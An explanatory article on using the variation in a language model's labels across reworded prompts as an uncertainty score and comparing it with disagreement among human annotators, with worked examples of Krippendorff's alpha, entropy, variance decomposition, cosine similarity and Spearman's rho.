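# Spread of a Model's Answers Across Prompts as a Measure of Uncertainty, Compared with Disagreement Among Human Annotators

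## Model answers that vary with the prompt, and annotators who disagree

Researchers increasingly use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label texts, a job that people used to do. They might ask a model whether a tweet is offensive or whether a speech is about taxes. The same model may label the same text differently when they reword the instruction. This variation can serve as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and researchers have begun to compare it with disagreement among people who label the same text, which has been studied for longer and in more depth.

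In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had six experts read transcripts of two-hour interviews from China and name the values, such as security, that mattered most to each speaker. They gave language models the same transcripts under eight versions of the task. Some versions added a short profile of the speaker, and others asked the model to start from 58 narrow values and work up to ten broad ones. The experts often disagreed about the same interview, and each model's answers often varied across the eight versions. If a model's answers vary most on the values the experts disagreed about, the interviews are probably unclear on those values. If they vary most on other values, the cause is more likely the model.

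### Items, prompts and two kinds of spread

An *item* is one piece of material to judge, such as an interview, a tweet, or a pair of sentences. A *category* is a label that an item can receive. The *prompt* is the text that tells the model what to do with the item, including any definitions and the format of the reply. *Annotators* are the people who label the same items, and *annotator disagreement* is how much their labels differ on an item or a category.

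A model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called *temperature* is low, the software nearly always draws the most probable token, and when it is high, the software draws other tokens more often. *Sampling spread* is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly with these random draws. *Prompt spread* is how much they vary when the prompt changes but the task does not.

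Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, run one prompt 30 times to measure how much a model's labels vary between identical runs. They separately run machine-generated paraphrases of the prompt to measure how much the labels vary with its wording. Their approach follows content analysis, where researchers check whether a coder repeats their own labels on a second pass and whether two coders agree with each other.

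The two spreads can differ a good deal. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. Median agreement was 0.91 across runs of the same design and 0.76 across designs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two figures come from slightly different statistics, so the gap is approximate, but agreement was higher across runs than across designs for every model. The researchers compared designs using the most common label from each set of three runs, which removed some of the random variation from the second figure. Repeating a single prompt can therefore make a model seem more consistent than it is.

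### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing labels and handles numerical scales as well as yes/no answers. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and negative values are possible when raters disagree more than chance would have them do.

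*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people answer a yes/no question about ten items and differ on four, so Dₒ is 0.4. Of their 20 answers, 14 are the same and 6 are the opposite. Two answers drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. It is this low because chance would have produced nearly as many agreements as the six observed.

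The correction has the largest effect when one label is rare. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, relabelled samples of 100 texts from 14 published political science studies. For one study, the three human coders agreed 90% of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.37 because few of the texts belonged to the category. In samples this small and unbalanced, changing a single label can change alpha substantially.

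Alpha can also measure how consistent a model's answers are across wordings of a prompt. Barrie and colleagues do this by treating each paraphrase as a rater. In the interview study, alpha was 0.389 among the six experts and 0.393 across prompts for Mistral, one of the models. The similarity means little, because alpha measures only the overall amount of agreement, and two groups can have the same alpha while disagreeing on entirely different items.

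### Why people disagree

Annotation projects have traditionally treated the majority label as the *ground truth* and the other labels as mistakes. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), explains that the older, more sophisticated statistical models also assume that each item has one hidden correct label, and estimate how often each annotator misses it.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their evidence came from crowd workers who labelled the relation between two terms in medical sentences. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence about antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about using DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The split was reasonable because that sentence only hints at what antibiotics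 do. Aroyo and Welty also found that stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in.

That argument relies on well-chosen examples. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested it more directly. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who marked on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. If disagreement were only noise around a true answer, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve, perhaps a wide one for a hard pair. They fitted a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster of ratings, which averaging would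 have hidden. Raters disagreed more when they saw a whole paragraph of context, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts also take more effort.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) gave disagreement among annotators its current name and distinguished it from errors, such as lapses of attention. Labeling practice has been slower to change. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and still describe a "consensus trap" in how the field collects labels.

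Several researchers have listed causes of disagreement among annotators. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares some of these lists and notes that their broad categories overlap but their details differ, depending on the task. Four causes matter most for a comparison with models.

- **Ambiguous material.** Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a speaker who complains that some venue is not large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Does it follow that the place doesn't hold many people? Three of five annotators said yes, and two said that the passage contradicts it.
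- **Vague instructions.** Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules for one of their 14 studies, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the same three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts, so much of the original disagreement had come from the rules.
- **Differing backgrounds.** Xu and Jurgens cite work that links political and racial attitudes to judgments of what is toxic. The effect depends on the task. For word similarity or sentiment, demographic differences do not consistently explain who gives which label.
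- **Carelessness and inconsistency.** Aroyo and Welty detect poor workers by looking for people who regularly depart from the crowd and rarely agree with any other individual either. Conscientious people waver too. Xu and Jurgens report a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks.

That last figure shows that some apparent disagreement between people is variation within each person. Even so, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, read the earlier research as attributing most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity and context, and only a small part to carelessness.

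### Why a model's answers vary

When a text is so ambiguous that two labels are almost equally probable, a small shift in the probabilities can change which one the model gives, and Barrie and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt produces such shifts. Vague instructions have a similar effect. If the prompt never defines "populist", each paraphrase can tilt the model towards a stricter or looser reading of the word.

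Models' answers also vary with wording and layout, which have little to do with the material or the definitions. Reiter and colleagues kept their definitions constant, but presenting tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. Batching increased the share labelled hate speech in three models and reduced it in four. Since the tweets were identical, this difference in direction must come from the models. People are also sensitive to the form of a questionnaire, but apparently less so. The share of tweets receiving a label had a standard deviation of about 3 points across five versions of the human task, compared with more than 5.5 across the model designs. The comparison is rough because the people and the models did not face the same set of versions.

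Random decoding also makes answers vary, which affects measurements of prompt spread. A researcher who runs each prompt only once cannot tell whether two answers differ because of the wording or the random sampling. Setting the temperature to its minimum does not fully solve this. Barrie and colleagues note that parallel computation on graphics chips introduces tiny numerical differences between runs, which can be enough to change the answer in a borderline case.

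Finally, a model may be unable to do the task, and its answers can then vary even when the text is clear. In the tweet study, the smallest Llama model's agreement with its own repeated runs ranged from 0.19 to 0.80, depending on the design. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified their coding rules, two of the weaker models got worse, probably because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. A researcher can sometimes establish that human coders are competent and then attribute any remaining disagreement to the text or the rules, but this is harder to do with a model.

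Prompt spread and annotator disagreement share some causes, chiefly unclear texts and unclear instructions. Other causes apply mainly to one or the other. Six experts bring six life histories to an interview, which have no obvious equivalent in one model given eight prompts, and random sampling of words affects only the model. A high prompt spread on an item is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that people would disagree about it. Early findings differ on whether the two spreads rise and fall together. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small prompt changes on texts that divided their human coders. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which uses a different measure of model uncertainty on content moderation data, finds that model uncertainty does not fully mirror human uncertainty.

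### Predicting errors and predicting disagreement

Uncertainty scores have two purposes, and a score can succeed at one while failing at the other. The first is to flag answers that are probably wrong. Testing this requires one correct label for each item, and the score does well if answers with a high spread are wrong more often. The second is to flag items on which people would disagree. Testing this requires several human labels for each item, regardless of which is correct.

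Suppose six of ten annotators call a post hateful and four do not. If a model answers "hateful" under every prompt, its zero spread correctly predicts no error by the majority label, but fails to predict the annotators' disagreement. Now suppose the post is a plain statement in a language the model barely handles, and the model's answers vary across prompts while the annotators all agree. The spread correctly indicates an error, but it would be misleading as a measure of human disagreement.

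Ni and colleagues therefore score models on the two tasks separately. One score measures how well a model predicts the majority label, and another measures whether the variance in its predicted labels rises and falls with the variance in the annotators' labels.

Mixing up the two purposes can penalise a model for correctly predicting how annotators split. The standard test of confidence, *calibration*, requires that answers given with 60% confidence be correct 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the six-to-four split exactly on a thousand such posts gives the majority label 60% each time. Measured against that label, it is right every time, so it counts as badly underconfident. Plank reports that measuring calibration against a human majority is problematic in theory and in practice when people genuinely disagree.

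A score can also be a weak predictor of both whether a model will repeat its own label and whether a person will agree with that label. When Reiter and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each label, the stated confidence was more closely related to repetition than to human agreement.

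## Turning the spread across prompts into an uncertainty score

To turn prompt spread into a score, a researcher writes several prompts for one task, runs the model on every item with each prompt, reduces each reply to a label, and computes how much the labels vary. The choices at each step affect what the score means.

### Writing the prompts

The prompts should differ only in ways that should not change the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such changes lower models' scores on standard benchmarks. It counts a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked 35 examples of each of the riskier kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The prompt kept the crucial information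 in 99.8% of the judged cases. This test needs an answer key, which annotation tasks often lack. Researchers can instead ask whether a careful human coder would have any reason to answer the two versions differently.

Paraphrases usually leave the task unchanged, but they can alter it by accident, for example by replacing "offensive" with "hateful". Researchers often have a language model write them. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for all the rewordings of a question at once. Machine-written paraphrases may also be too mild. In the Brittlebench tests, the most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the most damaging change to words and letters. For GPT-5 the figures were 5.7 and 9.3. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may make questions easier by standardising the language.

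Typos and stray characters also don't change the task, but they can have large effects. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points in the worst case. Such changes may disrupt a model's answers on clear and unclear items alike, so they are better for testing robustness than for finding unclear items.

Changing the output format keeps the task the same as long as the same labels remain available. A prompt can reorder the answer options or ask for the label in a different layout, but replacing yes/no with a five-point scale changes the task. Even a format change that keeps the task the same can shift the answers, as Reiter and colleagues found when they asked for a confidence score along with each label.

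Added context changes the task if it tells the model something about the item. Some prompts in the interview study included a profile of the speaker, and a human expert might reasonably change their answer after reading it, so part of the spread across those prompts may be a proper response to evidence. Personas are a harder case. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models survey questions about values, using 30 prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. Most descriptions were near-synonyms, such as "an average person" and "a typical individual", but one was a world citizen, who might well answer the survey's question about national pride differently from an average person.

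Some prompts keep the question but change the procedure for answering it, like the interview study's prompts that worked up from narrow values to broad ones. Two competent people following different procedures might also reach different answers, so the spread across these prompts depends on the method as well as the model. When a prompt set mixes paraphrases with new context and new procedures, the spread is much easier to interpret if it is reported separately for each kind of change.

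### Running the prompts and reading off the labels

Gao and colleagues found that adding altered prompts improved their score up to about five prompts, after which it levelled off. They aimed to predict errors over a whole dataset. For a single item, five prompts give only a coarse measure, because the share of "yes" answers can take just six values.

A program usually extracts the label from each reply, and it needs a rule for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its spread on those questions as undefined, because a spread of zero would have made refusal look like perfect stability. Free-text replies need to be grouped by meaning, so that "USA" and "The United States" count as one answer.

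### Measures of spread

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the standard deviation. If n prompts give the scores y₁ to yₙ, with average ȳ, it is

s = √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n )

The same formula works for yes/no answers when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. If p is the share of "yes" answers, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p).

Gini impurity is the probability that two answers drawn at random differ. For yes/no answers, it is 2p(1 − p), or twice the variance, where p is the share of yes answers. With more labels, it is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of answers that give label k.

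Shannon entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and an even split between two labels has an entropy of one bit. For eight prompts, the three measures give these values:

| Split of the eight answers | Standard deviation | Gini impurity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 6–2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 5–3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
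| 4–4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With two labels, the measures always rank items in the same order. But the first dissenting answer raises the standard deviation to two-thirds of its maximum and Gini impurity to less than half of its maximum. This difference affects averages over many items.

With three or more labels, the choice of measure can even change which item ranks as more uncertain. Suppose 20 prompts split 10–10 on one item and 14–3–3 on another. Gini impurity is higher for the first (0.50 against 0.47), while entropy is higher for the second (1.18 bits against 1.00), because entropy gives more weight to rare labels. Neither measure depends on how far apart the labels are. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, a split between 1 and 5 gets the same value as a split between 3 and 4, so the standard deviation is usually a better choice for ratings.

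For free text, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, avoid sorting the answers into groups at all. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The spread is the variance of each number across the answers, added up over the whole list. This equals the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the average embedding:

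U = Σ‖eᵢ − ē‖² / n

Two answers that partly overlap in meaning then add a little to the spread, whereas entropy counts them as either identical or entirely different.

SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, instead measures how well the answers to altered prompts match the answer to the original one:

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here y₀ is the original answer, yᵢ is the answer to altered prompt i, and s is the similarity of the two texts. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a less faithful paraphrase counts for less. A high c means high confidence.

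### Splitting the variance between and within prompts

The law of total variance separates the effect of the wording from that of random sampling:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance between the prompts' averages

For yes/no answers, let pⱼ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to prompt j, and let p̄ be the unweighted average of these probabilities.

total = p̄(1 − p̄) = p̄ − p̄²

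within = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = p̄ − average of pⱼ²

between = total − within = average of pⱼ² − p̄²

The last expression is the variance of the pⱼ themselves. It is zero when every prompt gives "yes" with the same probability.

Suppose prompt A gives "yes" with probability 0.9 and prompt B with probability 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within prompt A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within prompt B, which average to 0.17. Each prompt's probability lies 0.2 from the average, so the between-prompt variance is 0.2² = 0.04. About a fifth of the total variance therefore comes from the wording. Entropy splits similarly, with 0.73 of the total 0.88 bits within prompts and 0.15 between them. Embedding variance also splits this way, because the law of total variance holds for each number in the embedding and the results add up.

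The split requires repeated runs. Imagine three models, each answering a question under 100 prompts.

- The first gives "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half.
- The second gives "yes" with probability 0.7 on every prompt.
- The third always says "yes" on 70 of the prompts and always says "no" on the other 30.

With one run per prompt, a researcher gets about 70 "yes" answers from each model and a variance of about 0.21. But the part of that variance that comes from differences between prompts is 0.04 for the first model, zero for the second and 0.21 for the third. The researcher could distinguish the models by running each prompt twice, because the two runs would give the same answer 66% of the time for the first model, 58% for the second and 100% for the third.

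Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not separate the effect of changing the prompt from random variation between runs. They divided the variance in whether answers were correct into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to answers changing on the same question. The second part was about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt changes, because it includes any random variation. The second part leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect correctness.

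When each prompt is run only a few times, its average is noisy, so prompts will seem to differ when they do not. Cox and colleagues estimate that, for a model whose answers don't depend on wording, the measured between-prompt share would be about one divided by the number of runs per prompt. When they gave Llama 2-Chat six paraphrases of trivia questions with two runs each, the share was 53.5%, hardly more than the 50% expected from noise alone. With two paraphrases and six runs each, the share was only 38%, but this was stronger evidence that wording mattered because noise alone would produce 16.7%. A standard correction divides the within-prompt variance by the number of runs per prompt and subtracts the result from the between-prompt variance, which requires at least two runs per prompt.

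Setting the temperature to zero avoids most of this noise but changes what the spread measures, because only the most probable label then counts. Two prompts with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both produce "yes", so their difference is lost, while prompts at 0.51 and 0.49 produce opposite labels even though the between-prompt variance at normal temperature would be only 0.0001. Spread at temperature zero shows whether the wording changes the most probable label, which is useful if the researcher plans to label the data at that setting.

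### Is the between-prompt part "epistemic"?

Cox and colleagues call the between-prompt part *epistemic* uncertainty and the within-prompt part *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the material itself, as when a text has two equally good readings, so further learning doesn't remove it.

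Cox and colleagues take the formula from work on Bayesian neural networks, where the model's parameters vary. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data, and if those settings make different predictions about an item, more data would narrow them down. Cox and colleagues vary the wording of the question instead. The algebra is valid for anything that varies, so it can't justify the score's name by itself.

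Gao and colleagues give an example from GPT-3 that supports calling this spread uncertainty. They asked the model whether the rapper Jay-Z would turn 60 before the younger Kendrick Lamar. It answered "No", which is wrong, with a probability of 92%, so repeated sampling would mostly have produced the same answer. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes". A model with reliable information about the two ages would have answered every paraphrase the same way, and only rewording the question revealed that GPT-3 lacked it.

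But a lack of knowledge can also cause variance within a prompt, or no variance. A model that has never come across a fact may give each of two answers half of the time under every wording. All of its variance is then within prompts, although a single training document might remove it. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, with no variance. Variance between prompts can also come from an ambiguous text or vague instructions, when paraphrases favour different readings, and more knowledge will not reduce it.

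The results of Cox and colleagues also give little sign that the two parts measure different things. If only the between-prompt part reflected missing knowledge, it should predict wrong answers better, but with three paraphrases and four runs of each, the two parts predicted GPT-3.5's errors about equally well on both question sets. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, also describe sensitivity to prompts as epistemic, but they point to newer work that separates ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. "Between-prompt" is a safer term than "epistemic" because it describes what the researcher measured without assuming a cause. This matters most in annotation, where an item may have no single right answer for the model to know.

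### How much labels vary between equivalent prompts

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two labelling tasks, half in a formal style and half in a conversational one, and ran them at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The score was the share of items on which two prompts gave the same label, averaged over all pairs of prompts. This equals one minus Gini impurity, where impurity is the chance that two different prompts disagree. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, the score does not correct for chance agreement.

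In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Agreement between GPT-4o mini's labels under any two prompts averaged 0.71. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the expected type of answer, and worst when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone would expect if they asked the question. Few researchers would think to report which of these two prompts they used. One person wrote all 20 prompts, so prompts from several research groups might vary more.

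Liu found that taking the most common label from ten prompts raised agreement between the labels from two such sets of prompts to about 0.95. Voting this way makes labels more repeatable, but it can't correct an error that most of the prompts share.

The second task was to rate 1,200 statements on a six-point scale from true to blatantly false. Liu concludes that the labels were stable because the models could rely on factual knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. When Liu counted only identical ratings as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of the statements, so they disagreed on at least 29%. Liu bases the conclusion on how similar these figures were from one pair of prompts to the next, which is little evidence that the labels themselves stayed the same. Agreement varied by only about three percentage points under a second scoring rule that gives partial credit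 for near misses. Under that rule, ratings one step apart on the six-point scale get 80% of full credit, which hides many of the changes.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad measured prompt spread as the standard deviation over 30 prompts, and sampling spread as the standard deviation over ten runs of a single prompt. They added the two and divided by the spread between models to see whether a model's answer could be told apart from those of other models. The combined spread was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases, and more than five times as large in the worst case. Changing only the tone of the prompt, to friendly or combative, moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

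Nguyen and Ahmad's two measures of noise don't separate the variance cleanly. They ran the open-weight models at temperature zero for the prompt test and at temperature one for the repeated runs, so the two figures describe different settings. GPT-4o ran at its default temperature throughout, so its prompt spread includes random variation, and adding the two figures counts some of that noise twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no sampling spread because its runs were deterministic. Adding standard deviations also gives a larger total than adding variances and taking the square root. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound, so 49 is probably an overestimate.

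### Does a high score predict an error?

Cox and colleagues tested whether it is better to spend a fixed number of samples on one wording or on several. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and checked how well the spread of GPT-3.5's answers separated wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. These are the results for embedding variance:

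| Samples per question | Wordings × runs of each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 84.9 | 69.6 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 71.1 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

Six paraphrases with one run each did at least as well as 12 runs of a single wording. With one run per wording, a researcher can't separate the two parts of the variance, but the total is enough for finding errors. Cox and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, which improved the uncertainty scores but made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing improved the scores without reducing accuracy.

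The choice of measure mattered about as much as the paraphrases did. Plain entropy, which counts differently worded answers as different answers, stayed near 54% on Natural Questions, barely better than guessing, regardless of how the samples were distributed.

The benefit also depended on the model. With 12 samples on TriviaQA, moving from one wording to six raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% for Llama 2-Chat, which was trained further for conversation. For the base model without that training, AUROC went from 87.5% to 88.1%, which is within the variation between repeats. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional training makes models more sensitive to wording. They compared only one pair of models, both small and now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

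Gao and colleagues reported a larger gain from SPUQ. Across five models, it halved the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy compared with earlier methods. But part of the gain came from raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied and so lowers the confidence scores of models that tend to be overconfident.

In Wang and Zhang's benchmark of 24 methods, SPUQ ranked sixth of the 11 that compare several sampled answers, with an average AUROC of 77.6% over three sets of open-ended questions and four models. Averages for the 11 methods ranged only from 75.6% to 78.3%, so the ranking within the group means little. SPUQ did best of the group with GPT-5-mini on two of the question sets, and near the bottom with the smallest model on a set of questions about conversations.

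The ranking does not show that paraphrasing is useless, because the methods also differ in how they compare answers. Most methods that ranked above SPUQ check whether one answer implies or contradicts another. SPUQ, as Wang and Zhang ran it, compares embeddings, which can be similar even when two answers give different dates. A method that compares embeddings of answers to the unaltered question scored 76.5%, about a point below SPUQ. Cox and colleagues would predict a gap in this direction, but the two methods also combine their comparisons differently.

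SteerConf, the best method on open-ended questions with an average of 82.6%, also varied the prompt. It collects an answer and a confidence score under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, then combines the average confidence with how consistent the answers and confidence scores were. Its prompts are meant to push the model's confidence up or down, so they are not equivalent versions of one task.

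Wang and Zhang tested SPUQ only on open-ended questions, whereas annotators usually choose from a fixed list of labels. On Wang and Zhang's multiple-choice test, the ranking of the other methods changed considerably. SteerConf fell to 76.5%, while a method that has the model argue for each option before judging them reached 85.8%. All of these results are about predicting errors, not human disagreement.

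### Answers that are wrong under every prompt

A score based on spread can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using a medical exam question in which the model has to choose a drug for a pregnant woman with symptoms of Lyme disease. They shuffled the answer options several times, and Llama 3 8B chose different drugs for different orders. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug carries known risks in pregnancy. The score would flag only the first model's answer as uncertain.

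They ran 16 models on eight benchmarks with shuffled options, shuffled examples or paraphrases to find out how common each kind of error is. They classed an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen prompts gave the same result at least 80% of the time. Most errors were consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, but many more were inconsistent on the medical questions. This would explain why prompt spread can work well on one dataset and poorly on another, since it finds the errors that come from guessing and misses those that the model has learned. In annotation, a model would be making a learned error if it labelled all swearing as hate speech however the researcher worded the instruction.

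Stable accuracy does not rule out either problem. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the medical questions right under every set of prompts, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed with the prompt on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, and its answer changed on 31%. These percentages count a question if even one prompt gave a different answer, so they can rise but not fall as researchers add prompts.

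Ganesh and colleagues also examined four existing scores for detecting false answers, each computed from the original prompt alone. On three of the benchmarks, they compared each score's average for right and wrong answers, then for consistent and inconsistent ones. The averages for consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Those for right and wrong answers differed significantly in six of 12, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA. The test has limited power because it reduces each model's results to a pair of averages, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may predict individual errors better than the test suggests. The models were also fairly small and old, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

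## Comparing a model with experts: average answers, uncertainty structure and uncertainty magnitude

For each interview, Kostina and colleagues checked whether the model picks the same values as the experts on average, whether its answers across prompts vary most on the values the experts disagree about, and whether its answers vary as much overall as the experts' do.

A model can be compared with experts in three ways. The first compares the *mean profile*, which is the average score for each category, taken across prompts for the model and across people for the experts. The second compares *uncertainty structure*, meaning which categories are more uncertain than others, regardless of the amount. The third compares *uncertainty magnitude*, meaning how large the spread is overall. A model can match the experts on one of these and not on another, so each needs its own measure.

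### An example with five values

Suppose six experts read an interview and each picks the three most important of five values. A model does the same task under eight prompts. Score each value 1 if it is picked and 0 if it is not. A value's average score is then the share p of experts who picked it, or of prompts under which the model picked it. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Value | Experts' share | Experts' standard deviation | Model's share | Model's standard deviation |
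|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3/6 | 0.50 | 7/8 | 0.33 |
| Achievement | 6/6 | 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 4/6 | 0.47 | 6/8 | 0.43 |
| Hedonism | 5/6 | 0.37 | 3/8 | 0.48 |
| Power | 0/6 | 0 | 0/8 | 0 |

The experts are evenly split on Security, which the model picks under all but one prompt. The model's answers vary most on Hedonism, which five of the six experts pick.

These are population standard deviations, which divide by the number of raters n. Some statistics software divides by n − 1 instead, which would raise the experts' figures by about 10% and the model's by about 7%. The increases differ because the groups differ in size, so any comparison should include the formula used.

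### Average answers: cosine similarity

Let aₖ be the experts' average score for category k and bₖ the model's. The cosine similarity of the two profiles is

cos = Σ aₖbₖ / ( √(Σ aₖ²) × √(Σ bₖ²) )

The cosine equals 1 when the profiles are proportional to each other, and 0 when the experts and the model never pick the same category. In the example, the products add up to 2.25 and the two square roots are 1.546 and 1.571, so the cosine is 2.25 / (1.546 × 1.571) = 0.93.

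By share, the experts' top three values are Achievement, Hedonism and Benevolence, while the model's are Achievement, Security and Benevolence, even though the cosine suggests close agreement. Achievement alone contributes 1 of the 2.25, so agreement on this obvious value hides much of the disagreement on the others. Shares are also never negative, which tends to raise the cosine even for unrelated profiles.

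Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the scores. If annotators apply three labels to 80%, 40% and 20% of a set of texts and a model applies them to 40%, 20% and 10%, the cosine is 1, although the model uses every label half as often. This can happen when annotators may tick any number of labels, but not when everyone must pick exactly three.

Cosine similarity also does not measure spread. Three annotators who all rate a text 3 have the same average as three prompts that produce ratings of 1, 3 and 5. With yes/no picks, the average is the share of yes picks, which determines the standard deviation, so a model that matched every expert share exactly would also match every standard deviation. But a model could match every standard deviation and still give the opposite answers, because shares of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a standard deviation of 0.4.

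### Uncertainty structure: Spearman's rho

To compare structure, a researcher ranks the categories by standard deviation, once for the experts and once for the model. Categories with equal standard deviations share the average of their ranks. Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, rₖ and sₖ:

ρ = Σ(rₖ − r̄)(sₖ − s̄) / √( Σ(rₖ − r̄)² × Σ(sₖ − s̄)² )

| Value | Experts' rank | Model's rank |
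|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Power | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hedonism | 3 | 5 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 4 |
| Security | 5 | 3 |

The average rank is 3. The top of the fraction comes to 5.5 and the bottom to 9.5, so rho is 0.58.

The model ranks the three disputed values by uncertainty in exactly the reverse of the experts' order. The rho of 0.58, which would usually suggest moderate agreement, is positive only because neither the model's answers nor the experts' vary at all on Achievement and Power, so those two values tie for last place in both rankings.

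Rho does not depend on how large the standard deviations are. Suppose a change to the model halves each of them, to 0.17 for Security, 0.22 for Benevolence and 0.24 for Hedonism, with the zeros unchanged. The ranks stay the same, so rho is still 0.58. Kostina and colleagues point out that a model could therefore have a high rho and still be systematically over- or underconfident.

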